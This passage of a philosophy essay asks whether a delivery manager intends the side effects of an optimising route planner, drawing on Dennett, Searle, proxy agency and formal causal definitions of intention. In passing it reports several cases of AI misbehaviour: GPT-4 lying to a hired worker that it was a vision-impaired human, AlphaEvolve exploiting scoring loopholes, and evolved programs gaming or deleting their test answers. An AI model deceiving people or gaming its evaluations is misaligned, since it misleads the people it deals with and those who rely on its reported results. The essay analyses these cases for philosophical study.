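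The question is more useful for finding out what the manager had permitted. If the manager would have said "No, leave the breaks alone" on hearing Plan 4 described on Monday, then the permission had an unwritten limit, and the plan went beyond it. Lehman and colleagues warn about hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was once it has happened. A manager whose drivers are already complaining may therefore misjudge what their own answer would have been on Monday.

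### Luck and control

Since people can do things intentionally without intending them, the manager might have deprived the drivers of their breaks intentionally even if the transmission argument fails. In "Intentional Action" (1994), the philosophers Alfred Mele and Paul Moser argue that whether someone does something intentionally depends partly on luck. On their account, roughly, the result has to follow the person's plan closely enough and come from skill or control rather than chance. For example, someone trying to shut down a nuclear reactor might need a ten-digit code they don't know, type ten digits at random and get it right. It would be odd to say that they shut the reactor down intentionally, even though they were trying to.

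By this standard, the manager shortens delivery times intentionally, because the program compares all four plans and reliably returns the fastest. A partly random search like AlphaEvolve's can also be a reliable method, even though its results look more like luck, if a team expects one start in a thousand to succeed and arranges for several thousand starts. So there is a good case that the AlphaEvolve team found a faster procedure intentionally, even if it was surprised to succeed.

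The skipped breaks are not due to chance either, since the program would skip them every time, and the manager could have protected them with one line in the instruction. But being able to prevent something is a weak kind of control, and people could prevent many things they do not do intentionally. Mele and Moser also require the result to follow the person's plan. This manager planned to run the program and send out the answer, and the plan included nothing about breaks.

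Quillien, in *Luck and Intentional Action*, proposes a different explanation of luck's role: people call an action intentional when the person's desire for the outcome was a strong cause of it. When the outcome is left to chance, the desire looks like a weak cause. The manager's desire for shorter times was a strong cause of the shorter times. The manager had no desire for missing breaks, so on this theory there is no such desire to link them to.

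Ordinary judgments about luck are less consistent than these accounts suggest. In a puzzle that Ronald Butler posed in 1978, a man rolls a die hoping for a six and gets a six, but we do not say that he rolled it intentionally. Another man loads one chamber of a six-chambered revolver, spins the cylinder, fires at his victim and kills him. We say that he killed intentionally, although the odds were the same. Nadelhoffer (2004), in *The Butler problem revisited*, points to growing evidence that moral considerations affect such judgments. If so, the drivers might call the loss of their breaks intentional partly because it was bad for them.

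### Acting through a proxy

What one person does can count as another's action. In *Proxy Agency*, Ludwig (2017) gives the example of a corporation's lawyers filing bankruptcy papers, which counts as the corporation filing for bankruptcy. Individuals can also act through others. In 2017 a spokesman for Barack Obama, Kevin Lewis, denied that Obama or any White House official under him had ever ordered surveillance of a US citizen. In *Proxy Assertion*, Ludwig treats the denial as Obama's assertion, made through Lewis.

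Suppose Lewis had chosen the wording and Obama had not seen it beforehand. The assertion would presumably still have been Obama's, but Obama would not have intended those exact words. Someone can do a thing through a proxy without intending its details. So even if the program is the manager's proxy, and the manager therefore took away the breaks, it does not follow that the manager intended to.

It is also doubtful that the program is a proxy. *Proxy Responsibility* describes acting by proxy as performing an intentional action through another agent, and whether a route-planning program is an agent depends partly on whether it has aims of its own. The paper also treats authorisation as essential to the relationship. If Brian kills Scott on someone's orders, that person has not killed Scott by proxy, because nobody can authorise a crime.

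It follows, oddly, that if the law guarantees the drivers their breaks, the manager did not skip them by proxy, because the manager had no power to authorise skipping them. Premise 2 of the transmission argument is then also false for unlawful means, at least in this sense of "authorise". This does little to excuse the manager, just as someone who orders a killing is hardly less to blame because "killing by proxy" is the wrong name for it. The blame has to rest on something else, such as giving the order or, in the manager's case, giving a careless instruction.

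### Selected, but not intended

Even if nobody intended the drivers to lose their breaks, the loss was not an accident. The breaks disappeared because skipping them saves eight minutes, and without that saving Plan 4 would not have beaten Plan 2. An accident such as a van's puncture does not happen because it helps with anything.

This is the case for a third category, covering outcomes that a search selected because they improved the score. Biologists are used to explanations of this kind. Lehman and colleagues note that evolution has no foresight, yet the structures it produces are not random.

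A distinction from the philosopher Elliott Sober (1984) makes the category more exact. He described a toy in which balls fall through smaller and smaller holes, so that only the smallest reach the bottom, and the smallest all happen to be green. The toy selects green balls, but it selects them *for* being small. Similarly, the program selected a plan that removes the breaks and endangers the children. It selected the plan for the missing breaks and the school street, which both save time, but not for the danger, which saves none. So the missing breaks belong in the third category, and the danger to the children remains a side effect.

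The category also has practical value, because selected outcomes tend to recur. A puncture on Tuesday gives little reason to expect another on Wednesday, but the program will skip the breaks every day until someone changes the objective or adds a rule. Even such a change may not be enough. Lehman and colleagues describe a researcher, Krcah, who bred simulated creatures to jump and scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some evolved into tall towers that didn't move. He then measured instead how far the block that started lowest got from the ground, and the search produced creatures on long poles that kicked up their feet and fell over head first, which improved their score almost tenfold without any jumping.

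Some things that happen during a search fall outside the category. In another of these stories, researchers scored programs by comparing their output with correct answers stored in text files. One program deleted the files when it ran, and because of the way the test worked, it and all the others then received perfect scores. The deletion was an accident of the search, because it happened while the program was being tested, before any score could have favoured it. Selection might well have preserved the behaviour afterwards.

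"Selected" does not seem to be a category between "intended" and "accidental". It describes how an outcome came about, while "intended" describes the principal's mind, so an outcome can be both, as when a manager reads Plan 4, likes it and orders a resting driver back to work. Even so, a manager who did not intend an outcome claims too much by calling it an accident, because lack of intent alone does not make an outcome accidental.

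A more worrying objection is that the category gives firms an excuse, since they could profit from a ruthless search and truthfully say they never intended what it did. But this excuses them only if blame requires intention. Anyone who sets up a process that favours whatever raises the score can be answerable for setting it up carelessly, which is close to Hilbert's view.

### Credit and blame

In the 2023 comment *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry*, Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues argue that users of generative AI can deserve blame for bad output more easily than credit for good output. Recklessness or negligence is enough for blame, even if the person did not intend the result, but credit requires some effort, talent or sacrifice. A tool that removes most of the work therefore reduces the credit but not the blame. They expect this to produce "achievement gaps", in which people's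 work yields useful results that none of them can claim as an achievement.

Neither half of the argument requires anyone to have intended the particular output. A user with only a general intention can still be careless or skilful.

Some experience with AlphaEvolve fits the argument. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), Javier Gómez-Serrano and his colleagues tried the system on 67 mathematical problems. It slightly improved on the best known solution in 23 of them and matched it in 36. Gómez-Serrano said that an expert might have obtained any one of the results in a few months. His team, who were not experts in many of the fields, got comparable results in a day or two. It would be strange to give them as much credit for each result as we would give someone who had spent months on it.

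One reply is that skill is still needed, but in different parts of the work. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) report that, in their own work with AlphaEvolve, the system always did much better when the user was an expert in the problem. In one experiment it was looking for small sets of points with a certain property, and the sets it found were much larger than the smallest known. When the researchers told it that a smaller size was possible, it eventually found sets of that size. The system also exploited loopholes in the scoring, so somebody had to write scores without them. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) lists this among the mathematician's jobs, along with interpreting the results and supplying the proofs. People who do this work well deserve credit for it, but the reply doesn't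 apply to a user who types a request and accepts whatever comes back.

One could also object that the asymmetry appears only because we are comparing blame for carelessness with credit for the quality of the output. If we consider only the checking, a user who publishes generated text without checking it deserves blame, and one who checks it thoroughly deserves credit. This objection has some merit, but degrees, prizes and bonuses often reward the output itself, and in those cases the asymmetry remains.

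Public opinion seems to partly support the asymmetry. *Credit and blame for AI-generated content* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) reports a study in four countries that compared standard language models with models trained further on the user's own earlier writing. Participants generally gave users more credit for good output when the model was personalised, but personalisation mostly made no significant difference to blame for harmful output. Credit seems to have depended on how much the user contributed to the work. The study is evidence of what people think users deserve, and they could be wrong about it.

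On Porsdam Mann and colleagues' argument, the delivery manager deserves little credit for the 41-minute average because they typed only one instruction, but they could still be to blame for the lost breaks if it was careless not to mention them. A manager who had thought to protect the breaks would have got slower deliveries and would deserve more credit.

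## Whether a program's aims are borrowed from the person who set them

The transmission argument started from the manager, but another argument that the manager intended the skipped breaks starts from the program. A route-planning program seems to have no aims of its own, and if it aims at shorter delivery times, that is only because the manager does. The argument concludes that the manager aims at whatever the program aims at. Whether this works depends on exactly what a program borrows from the people who use it.

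### Original and derived intentionality

Daniel Dennett and John Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, give the example of the printed sentence "Napoleon was exiled to Elba". The ink marks are about Napoleon only because people who have beliefs about him use such marks to communicate, so their intentionality is *derived*. A thought about Napoleon seems different, because nobody has to interpret it before it can be about him. Many philosophers therefore say that thoughts have *original* intentionality. John Searle calls it "intrinsic" and, in *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, treats the meaning of language as derived from this more basic, biological capacity of the mind.

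Putting words into a machine doesn't seem to give them meaning of their own. Dennett and Haugeland imagine loading an encyclopedia into a computer that answers typed questions. The answers would still have only the meaning that people gave them, even though a naive user might think there was someone on the other end.

Haugeland (1981), in *Semantic engines*, describes a computer as an automatic formal system, which moves tokens according to rules, as in a game. The rules do not depend on what the tokens stand for. He shows, for example, that a solitaire game with pegs on a board is essentially the same as one in which the player moves 33 marked dominoes between two baskets. Similarly, if someone gave the route-planning program litres of fuel for each street instead of minutes, it would go through the same steps and return the plan that uses the least fuel. The figure 41 stands for minutes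 because people enter the street times in minutes and interpret the result as minutes.

### Dennett's attack

Dennett thinks that human thoughts have no original intentionality either. *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (Dennett, 1988) starts with a soft-drink machine that accepts US quarters. A quarter puts the machine into an internal state that we might describe as meaning "this is a quarter". If a metal slug puts it into the same state, we say it has made a mistake. But the machine responds to anything with the right physical properties. Only the intentions of the people who designed, built, own and use it make it a detector of quarters rather than of quarters-or-slugs.

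Dennett then imagines the machine being moved to Panama. Vending machines could not tell Panama's quarter-balboas of 1966 to 1984 from US quarters, because American mints struck both coins from the same stock. If the local Pepsi-Cola franchise holder chooses the machine because it can detect quarter-balboas, its internal state now means "this is a quarter-balboa" and a US quarter counts as a slug, even though nothing inside the machine has changed. Dennett thinks that if the machine had arrived in Panama by accident, its first acceptance of a quarter-balboa would have meant nothing.

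Believers in original intentionality can agree with all of this, since they never thought vending machines had any. Dennett's next example is meant to be harder for them. Suppose you want to see the twenty-fifth century and have a capsule that can keep you in hibernation until 2401. The capsule needs energy and protection until then, and a fixed installation could not move if someone built a motorway through it. So you put the capsule inside a giant robot. You will be unconscious, so the robot has to find energy, avoid danger and make its own plans. It may have to compete with other people's robots or form alliances with them. It will monitor its own states and be able to report on them. Some of its secondary goals may take a century to carry out, and another robot might persuade it to stop protecting you.

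Anyone who holds that no artefact has original intentionality must deny it to this robot too, however sophisticated it is. Dennett argues that our own intentionality would then be derived from natural selection, just as the robot's is derived from its role as your protector. He borrows the biologist Richard Dawkins's description of living things as "survival machines" for their genes. Genes cannot plan, so natural selection produced creatures that can, and those creatures may come to care about things that do nothing for their genes.

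Natural selection has no foresight and represents nothing, but it did favour hearts for pumping blood, not for the sound they make. Dennett thinks the chain of derivation can reasonably end there, because this explains how a mindless process could produce creatures with reasons in mind. He says it also follows that a shopping list in your head has no more intrinsic meaning than one on paper. On his view, if two readings of a thought fit its function equally well, no deeper fact decides between them.

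In *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett (1994) recalled his surprise that philosophers dismissed or ignored the claim about survival machines, since the biology behind it was not controversial. One can accept the biology, though, and still doubt what he concludes from it. Selection explains why we have brains that can think about shops and closing times, but it is much less obvious that my thought that the shop shuts at five gets its meaning from selection.

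### Two replies

Searle replies that blind physical causes cannot set standards such as truth and consistency for beliefs, any more than one billiard ball can mean something by hitting another. This is a problem for Dennett, who himself holds that natural selection is blind. Dennett can answer that selection does set a kind of standard, since a heart that doesn't pump is failing at what hearts are for. The two then disagree about whether "what hearts are for" is a fact about hearts or just a useful way for us to describe them. Dennett thinks that such descriptions are indispensable and that no further fact settles the hard cases, while Searle thinks a thought's meaning must be more definite than that.

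Fred Dretske agreed with Searle about ordinary computers. In a 1985 lecture that Dennett quotes, he said that computers have no access to what their symbols represent. We assign the vending machine its function, so the meaning of its states depends on our purposes. But an animal that learns from repeated experience can acquire an internal state with a function in the animal's own life that doesn't depend on anyone else's purposes. Dretske told Dennett that the survival robot might acquire original intentionality in the same way, though it could not have it when first built.

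The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that Dretske's account requires a sharp line between learning and using what one has learned, because on that account a state can misrepresent something only after its meaning is fixed. Fodor questioned whether learning ends at a definite moment. Dennett added that if trial and error in one lifetime can give a state its meaning, trial and error over millions of years should do the same for innate states. Dretske answered that there are no innate concepts or beliefs, which is a lot to accept for the sake of the theory.

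This dispute matters little for the delivery example. The program compares four totals and learns nothing, so Searle, Dretske and Dennett would all say that its aims have derived meaning at most.

### From borrowed meaning to intended outcome

The argument about the manager can now be put more exactly:

1. The meaning of the program's aims comes from the manager.
2. The program aims at a plan in which the drivers skip their breaks.
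3. So the manager intends the drivers to skip their breaks.

Premise 1 is roughly right, but the developers also help give the program's states their meaning. They decided that certain numbers would stand for minutes and certain lines for streets. The manager's role is closer to that of the franchise holder in Panama, who picks an existing machine for a job. If giving a program's states their meaning were enough to make someone intend what it does, the developers would also intend the missing breaks at a firm they may never have heard of.

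Premise 2 is true only in a loose sense. The program may well have a symbol for a driver's stop, and it ranks plans with fewer stops higher. But it has no symbol for danger, and perhaps none for a school. Since symbols with derived meaning mean only what somebody has assigned them to mean, the argument could not show that the manager intended the danger to the children, even if it showed that the manager intended the effect on the drivers' breaks.

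The bigger problem is that the conclusion doesn't follow. The manager lends the program a meaning, such as that the figure 41 is about minutes. An intention is an attitude towards an outcome, and the manager can lend the meaning without having the intention. For example, the vending machine's owner doesn't intend it to accept slugs, which is why accepting one is a mistake. If the owner intended everything the machine accepted, it could never make a mistake.

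The slug is a malfunction, whereas the route-planning program worked perfectly, so a defender of the argument could fairly reply that the two cases differ. But the survival robot can work perfectly too. Suppose that in 2250 it drains a village's reservoir because the capsule needs water. It is doing exactly what its owner built it to do, and everything it does gets its purpose from the owner's wish to survive. Yet the owner lost consciousness long before anyone founded the village, and has no attitude towards it. We might well blame the owner for building such a robot, but it would be a strange use of "intend" to say that the owner intended to take this village's water.

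Dennett's own theory provides another counterexample. If he is right, our aims derive from natural selection just as the program's derive from the manager. By the same reasoning, selection would intend whatever we aim at, so it would intend that a couple using contraception have no children. But selection intends nothing, so on Dennett's view aims can derive from a source that doesn't intend any of the outcomes.

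If we limit the principle to sources that have minds, as the manager does, we need to know what was in the manager's mind, and we learn nothing from the program's aims being borrowed. Rejecting Dennett's theory does not help either. If Searle is right, the manager's mind is the real source of the program's meaning, and a manager who never considered the breaks had no thought about them to pass on.

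The search still selected the missing breaks for the time they save. Dennett calls reasons like this "free-floating" rationales. A newly hatched cuckoo tries to roll the other eggs out of the nest. The reason is that the other chicks would compete with it for food and attention, but the cuckoo presumably has no idea of this. The eight minutes are the same kind of reason, since neither the manager nor the program had them in mind.

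### Whether the program acts

The argument so far rests on the assumption that the program does something on the manager's behalf. Two philosophers who both hold that AI systems depend on people disagree about whether that assumption is correct.

Popa, in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, allows programs a *minimal agency*, which requires only that a system be distinct from its surroundings and act by itself according to some goal or norm. This is much weaker than having intentions, which programs can count as having under some formal tests. Popa's main example is an app that monitors a user's mental health. It may learn to recognise warning signs that nobody listed for it and may set itself sub-goals, but the goal of improving the user's health belongs to the people who designed and approved the app.

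Popa doesn't take this as support for the borrowed-aims argument, though it could sound like it. In another of Popa's cases, a robot toy learns to entertain a child by running around the flat, then collides with the child and injures them. The toy was pursuing its designers' goal, but Popa treats the injury as an unintended consequence that better design should screen out. Popa assesses both whether the machine serves the goal people gave it and whether it undermines other norms, such as safety. Plan 4 serves its goal very well but does badly on other norms. Popa would trace responsibility for that to the people who set the goals and designed the system, and possibly to the institutions that approved it.

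Calderonio (2025), in *The Start Button Problem*, denies that the machine acts. He imagines an automated car factory that does nothing until someone presses a start button. One day a part is missing, and the robots build a substitute out of other parts, so the finished car differs from the design. Calderonio says the robots did not decide to adapt but executed a program that included adapting, so what they did was not an action.

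Calderonio takes the same view of a well-known test of GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. Testers from the Alignment Research Center suggested that it hire an online worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the testers prompted the model to reason about its reply, and it then claimed to be a person with a vision impairment. The lie was a means that the testers had not specified, much like the skipped breaks, but Calderonio still considers it only the execution of human input.

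Calderonio's main argument is that a machine cannot refuse to start. A person whose alarm goes off can stay in bed, but the factory has to run once someone presses the button. Yet being started by someone else doesn't seem to settle whose action it is. If doctors wake a patient from a coma with a drug, what she does next is still her own action. Calderonio could reply that she, unlike the factory, can change her mind, but then his argument depends on the ability to refuse or change course rather than on who pressed the button. He does consider a program that can refuse instructions, and says that its refusals carry out the will of the programmer who wrote the rule, which is convincing when somebody did write such a rule.

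Pressing the button also combines two jobs, starting the machine and choosing its purpose. In the delivery firm, the manager might decide on the objective and a clerk might type it in. The clerk has then pressed the button, but few people would hold the clerk responsible for the drivers' breaks. Popa handles this case better by looking for the people who set the goal.

Calderonio is less certain about responsibility than his conclusion suggests. When he first describes the missing part, he says it may be too much to hold the person who pressed the button responsible for the whole outcome. He concludes that this person takes full responsibility for the output because they knew that something unforeseeable might happen and went ahead, but he adds that this responsibility does not fit easily within the usual categories of intent, fault and causation. Although he treats the human as the only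 agent, he does not say that the human intended the result.

Which of them is right matters little to the question of intention. If the program acts, it skipped the breaks in pursuit of the manager's goal; otherwise, perhaps the manager skipped them by running it. As with acting through a proxy, we can't tell from either description what the manager was aiming at.

### When nobody wrote the goal down

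In the delivery example, the manager typed the objective. Suppose the firm instead trains a new program on ten thousand old routes, each of which the manager scored at the time. Nobody writes down what makes a route good, and the program learns this from the scores.

Popa and Calderonio both think that a system that learns still depends on people. Popa holds that the system's goals still come from the programming and training that designers set up. Calderonio says that even abilities nobody programmed need an input before they do anything. Both claims seem right, but training makes it harder to say what the program's aim is.

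The manager gave high scores to fast routes, but vans on fast routes were also rarely stationary, so we can't tell from the scores whether the program learned to find fast routes or to keep vans moving. Dennett describes a similar case, in which a tribe has a word, "glug", for the gas in their marshes. The only gas they have called glug is methane, but when visitors show them acetylene, they call that glug too. Dennett thinks that until they learn some chemistry, there may be no answer to whether they have made a mistake or "glug" covers both gases. Others, such as Hilary Putnam, think there is an answer even if nobody can find it.

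If Dennett is right, the trained program may have no definite aim until it meets a case where keeping the vans moving doesn't speed up deliveries. Until then, the claim that the manager intends whatever the program aims at would have nothing definite to apply to. If Putnam is right and the program learned to keep the vans moving, it has an aim that the manager never had. If the program is instead *for* fast deliveries, because that is why the firm trained it, then cutting breaks just to keep the vans moving, even where this saved no time, would count as a malfunction, like a vending machine accepting a slug.

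Dretske's theory also raises the possibility that training gives a program its own aims. Fodor's complaint about the whistle is weaker here, because engineers often fix a program's settings when training ends. But fixing them doesn't show whether the program learned to aim for speed or for movement. If the aims are the program's own, premise 1 of the borrowed-aims argument is false. The manager would be more like someone who tells a human dispatcher to speed things up, and nobody thinks that person intends each of the dispatcher's own aims.

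Language models are a difficult case for all these views. They learn from text that people wrote, and often from people's ratings of their answers. Searle's view suggests treating a model like the computerised encyclopedia, whose answers have only the meaning that people give them. Dretske's view leaves more room for a model to have aims of its own, because training might produce internal states with functions that nobody assigned. But when human raters decide what counts as a good answer, those functions depend partly on the raters' purposes, which Dretske wanted to exclude. A delivery robot that ran out of charge whenever it misjudged a hill, and learned from that, would be closer to Dretske's animals. Dennett would not expect a sharp line between any of these systems and us.

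Training probably makes more difference to what the manager can foresee. A manager who types "minimise average delivery time" can reread the instruction and notice that it leaves out the breaks. If the manager instead trained the program on old scores, there is no such instruction to reread, and the manager would have to test the program on routes where a fast plan and a decent one differ.

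## Tests of intention written for optimising programs

A firm can learn something about what its program aims at by changing the situation and checking whether the program still returns the same plan. Since the late 2010s, computer scientists have built formal definitions of intention on this idea, partly so that engineers and courts could apply them to machines. The definitions also work for people, so the same test applies to the route-planning program and its manager.

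### A causal model of the delivery firm

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, base their test on a *causal model*, which lists the variables that matter in a situation and gives a rule for how each depends on the others. One variable is the agent's decision. Chance variables depend on the decision, on one another or on luck. Utility is a number for how good the outcome is by the agent's standards. The agent makes the decision with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability.

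The route-planning program's decision is which of the four plans to return. Two variables record whether the drivers skip their breaks and whether the vans use the school street. The average delivery time is 55 minutes, minus eight if the drivers skip their breaks and minus six if the vans use the school street. The lower this average, the higher the program's utility. Another variable, the danger to the children, depends on whether the vans use the school street, but nothing else in the model depends on that danger.

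Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if the outcome depends on the agent's decision and the agent's utility depends on the outcome, directly or through other variables. The danger depends on the program's decision but does not affect its utility, so the program cannot intend the danger.

### Guaranteeing an outcome

Ward and colleagues reach their definition in three steps. First, an agent intends to cause an outcome if another action would be just as good were that outcome guaranteed under it. In their example, Alice waters her plants, which makes them grow. If the plants were certain to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them, so she intends the growth.

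Applying this to Plan 4 means taking Plan 1 as the other action and setting one variable at a time to its value under Plan 4. The calculation only requires changing that variable by hand and leaving the rest of Plan 1 alone, even if the result is odd to imagine, such as vans passing the school on a plan that keeps to the main roads.

| Outcome guaranteed under Plan 1 | Average delivery time |
|---|---|
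| None | 55 minutes |
| Danger to children | 55 minutes |
| Vans use the school street | 49 minutes |
| Drivers skip their breaks | 47 minutes |
| Vans use the school street and drivers skip their breaks | 41 minutes |

Neither the skipped breaks nor the school street alone would make Plan 1 as good as Plan 4, so by the first step the program intends neither. That seems wrong, because the program chose Plan 4 for both savings. People also act for several reasons at once. A donor may want to help others, look generous and pay less tax, but would keep the money if giving it achieved only one of these.

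The second step therefore allows a set of outcomes. The agent intends every outcome in the set if guaranteeing all of them would make the other action just as good, but guaranteeing only some of them would not. The skipped breaks and the school street form such a set, so the program intends both. Adding the danger to the set would still give 41 minutes, but the danger isn't needed to reach that figure. It belongs to no minimal set, so the program does not intend it.

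The third step limits the claim to the circumstances in which the choice of plan affects the outcome. Suppose that on one day in ten roadworks close the main roads, and the vans have to pass the school whichever plan the program returns. On those days, the program does not intentionally send them there. Guaranteeing that they use the school street on the other nine days is enough to make up the difference, so the program intends that route only on those nine days.

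Plans 2 and 3 are also alternatives to Plan 4. Plan 2 would average 41 minutes if the drivers skipped their breaks, and so would Plan 3 if the vans used the school street. Comparing Plan 4 with all three alternatives therefore gives the same verdict.

### The manager takes the test

The manager can also be treated as the agent, choosing between running the program and leaving the vans on Plan 1. The causal model then has to describe the situation as the manager sees it. Ward and colleagues explain why with a case from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, gets so agitated that he loses control of the car, and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be his uncle. In Louis's model, the pedestrian and the uncle are different people, so he did not intend to kill his uncle by running over the pedestrian.

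The test gives the same result for a manager who expects Plan 4 in full as it does for the program. The manager intends the skipped breaks and the school street but not the danger, even if sure that the danger will follow. Disliking the skipped breaks makes no difference, because if the manager regards them as a drawback worth three minutes, that drawback counts equally against running the program and against the imagined version of Plan 1 in which the drivers skip their breaks.

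If the manager expects the program to cut the breaks but has never thought about the school street, the manager expects an average of 47 minutes. Guaranteeing skipped breaks under Plan 1 also gives 47, so the manager intends the skipped breaks and nothing about the school. If the manager has thought about neither the breaks nor the school street, a shorter delivery time is the only outcome of the search in the manager's model, so the manager intends only that.

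On this definition, a program can intend a means that its principal does not, even though the principal gave it its objective. This counts against the argument that the manager intends whatever the program aims at. But it does not independently support the argument from ignorance. The definition requires an outcome to be in the agent's model before the agent can intend it, so it assumes that argument's first premise.

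The test is stricter for a manager who only suspects what the program will return. Suppose the manager thinks the program is equally likely to return Plan 2, with its 49 minutes, or Plan 3, with its 47, and so expects 48 on average. Leaving the vans on Plan 1 would be just as good if the vans used the school street in the case where the program returns Plan 2, and the drivers skipped their breaks in the case where it returns Plan 3. So if the program returns Plan 3, the test implies that the manager intentionally caused the skipped breaks.

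Because each intention is confined to its own circumstances, this avoids the contradiction that arose for Bratman, in which the manager would intend the drivers both to rest and not to rest. But a manager who thought there was only one chance in a hundred of the drivers losing their breaks would still be judged to have intended that loss if it happened. That is sensible for an assassin who takes a shot that is very unlikely to hit and succeeds, but it seems harsh on a manager who was not trying to cut the breaks.

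### Choosing the variables and the alternatives

Ward and colleagues developed their definition from one in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018). The earlier definition uses guarantees to find which variables an agent intends to affect, then takes the agent to intend the best value it thinks those variables can have.

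Ward and colleagues object to this last part. Suppose that on public holidays the firm has so few parcels that every plan averages 35 minutes. The best possible value is then 35, so on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition the program intends a 35-minute average, which it cannot influence. It does not intend the 41-minute average it achieves on ordinary days, even though that average is why it chose Plan 4. Under the newer definition, the program intends the 41-minute average and not the 35-minute one. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner do note that their definition works best when actions have fairly certain results. They say that someone who buys a lottery ticket *hopes* to win the top prize, and that it would be strange to say the buyer intends to.

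Another difficulty for both definitions is deciding which alternatives to include. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine someone who takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. If the alternative is no job, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her. If the alternative is another job with the same pay, he intends only to impress her, because he would have earned the money anyway.

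A delivery firm could exploit this. If Plan 2 is the only alternative, using the school street no longer counts as something the program intends, because both plans use it. The firm could say that Plan 2 is the natural comparison because everyone in the trade drives past the school. Including every alternative can also give the wrong result. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a philanthropist who cares equally about schools and clinics and picks a programme that supports five schools and four clinics over one that supports two schools and five clinics. With every alternative included, he counts as intending to support only the schools.

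The choice of variables matters even more. In one version of the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and someone diverts it onto a loop where it hits one man and stops. If the model has separate variables for hitting the man and for his death, the person who diverts the trolley intends only to hit him, since that is what stops the trolley. If one variable covers both, the person also intends his death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think a single variable is appropriate when the person cannot imagine one without the other.

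The same trick works on the drivers' breaks. Whoever builds the model can split "the drivers skip their breaks" into "the vans keep moving" and "the drivers get no rest". Only the first saves time, so the program intends the vans to keep moving but does not intend the drivers to go without rest. The drivers could fairly object that in their vans these are the same thing, but the arithmetic does not require the model's builder to treat them as one.

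A model can also count something the agent wanted as unintended. Suppose the manager wants customers to have their parcels sooner, and also wants the bonus that comes with a 41-minute average. Guaranteeing the 41-minute average also guarantees the bonus, so no minimal set needs to include the bonus. Guaranteeing the bonus alone isn't enough, because the manager cares about the customers too. The bonus therefore counts as unintended. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner found this problem in the case of a student who wants both good grades and the job they lead to. They solve it by adding a variable for the satisfaction the grades bring. This is a reasonable repair, but it depends on already knowing the right answer.

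### A definition for lawyers

*Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) starts instead from criminal law, mostly that of England and the United States, and lists twelve requirements for a definition of intent. For instance, the agent must have had a choice and must have been able to foresee the result, judged by its own beliefs. A directly intended result need not be likely. Means are intended as much as ends are. The relevant intention is the one the agent had when it acted, which is also a reason not to ask whether the manager would have kept the skipped breaks after learning of them.

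Ward and colleagues say that their definition meets several of these requirements, but it deliberately leaves out Ashton's requirement that side effects count as *obliquely* intended when the agent is almost certain of them. Ashton's example is a man who bombs an aircraft for the insurance money and does not want to kill the passengers. Even if the bomb is unreliable, the man obliquely intends their deaths, because they are almost certain to die if it goes off. Similarly, a manager who knows that Plan 4 will endanger children obliquely intends the danger, but does not intend it at all under Ward and colleagues' definition.

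Ashton's definition of *direct* intent is broader still. An agent directly intends a foreseen result if the agent wanted it, or if other available actions were less likely to cause it. Plan 3 would have been less likely to endanger children, so the manager who foresees the danger directly intends it. Bratman's Strategic Bomber likewise directly intends the deaths he foresees, because he could have stayed at home. Ashton defends the second condition as a description of what courts do. They cannot observe a defendant's aim, so they infer it from the choice, as when someone fires a gun at another person's head. That inference is strong because there are few other reasons to do so. But saving time is an obvious other reason to take a fast street, and a condition that ignores it leaves very little difference between direct and oblique intent.

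Ashton is more cautious about inferring the principal's intent from the program's. He says that intent in an algorithm might not prove intent in its owner, but could be useful evidence of the owner's state of mind. The results of such a test would certainly be relevant if somebody had shown them to the manager before the plan went out, because the manager would then have foreseen the skipped breaks.

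### An automated check for double effect

All these definitions infer what an agent intends from its choices and preferences. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord argue in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2017) that this is not always possible. Winning a million dollars has high utility for most people, but they do not intend to win it because they know it is out of reach. Ward and colleagues can answer this particular example, because under their definition nobody can intend an outcome they believe they cannot influence.

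Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also imagine two driverless cars with the same utility function, each forced to hit either a person or a dog. Both hit the dog, but one has learned to like killing dogs and intends to kill this one. This example is less convincing, because a liking for killing dogs would presumably show up in the car's utility function.

The researchers' own software tests whether an action satisfies the doctrine of double effect, but doesn't assess how much moral weight the doctrine has. The action must not be forbidden, and its benefits must exceed its harms by a set margin. The agent must intend a good effect and no bad one, and the bad effects must not be a means to the good ones. The researchers ran the software on two cases in which a trolley is about to kill two people. The agent can switch the trolley to a side track, where it will kill one person, in the first case, and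 push one person in front of it in the second. Switching passed, while pushing failed only because the death was a means of stopping the trolley.

To test whether one effect is a means to another, the software removes every statement about the things involved in the first effect and checks whether the second still follows. The result can depend on wording. If the model contains the statement "the children are in danger", the software removes the statements about the children, the average is still 41 minutes, and the danger counts as a side effect. If the statement is "the children on the school street are in danger", the software also removes the statements about the street, so the 41-minute average no longer follows and the danger counts as a means. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord admit that their definition is far from perfect and gives unintuitive results when two effects share an object.

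Someone must also give the software the agent's intentions, or something from which it can derive them. In the trolley runs, the researchers entered an obligation to save the two people, and the software derived the intention from that. So it could check a plan against the doctrine once the manager's intentions were known, but it could not determine whether the manager intended the skipped breaks.

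### Testing trained systems

Nobody can directly read a trained system's beliefs, so Ward and colleagues give a second version of their definition that uses only behaviour. The tester fixes an outcome in the world and checks whether the system changes its behaviour. If it does, the outcome was part of its reason for acting as it did.

They prove that the two versions agree for an agent that always chooses the best available action, provided it keeps its original action only when that action is strictly better. This condition matters for the delivery program because all four plans average 41 minutes if a tester fixes both the skipped breaks and the school street. A program that settled ties in favour of Plan 4 would still choose it, and would therefore appear to have intended neither outcome.

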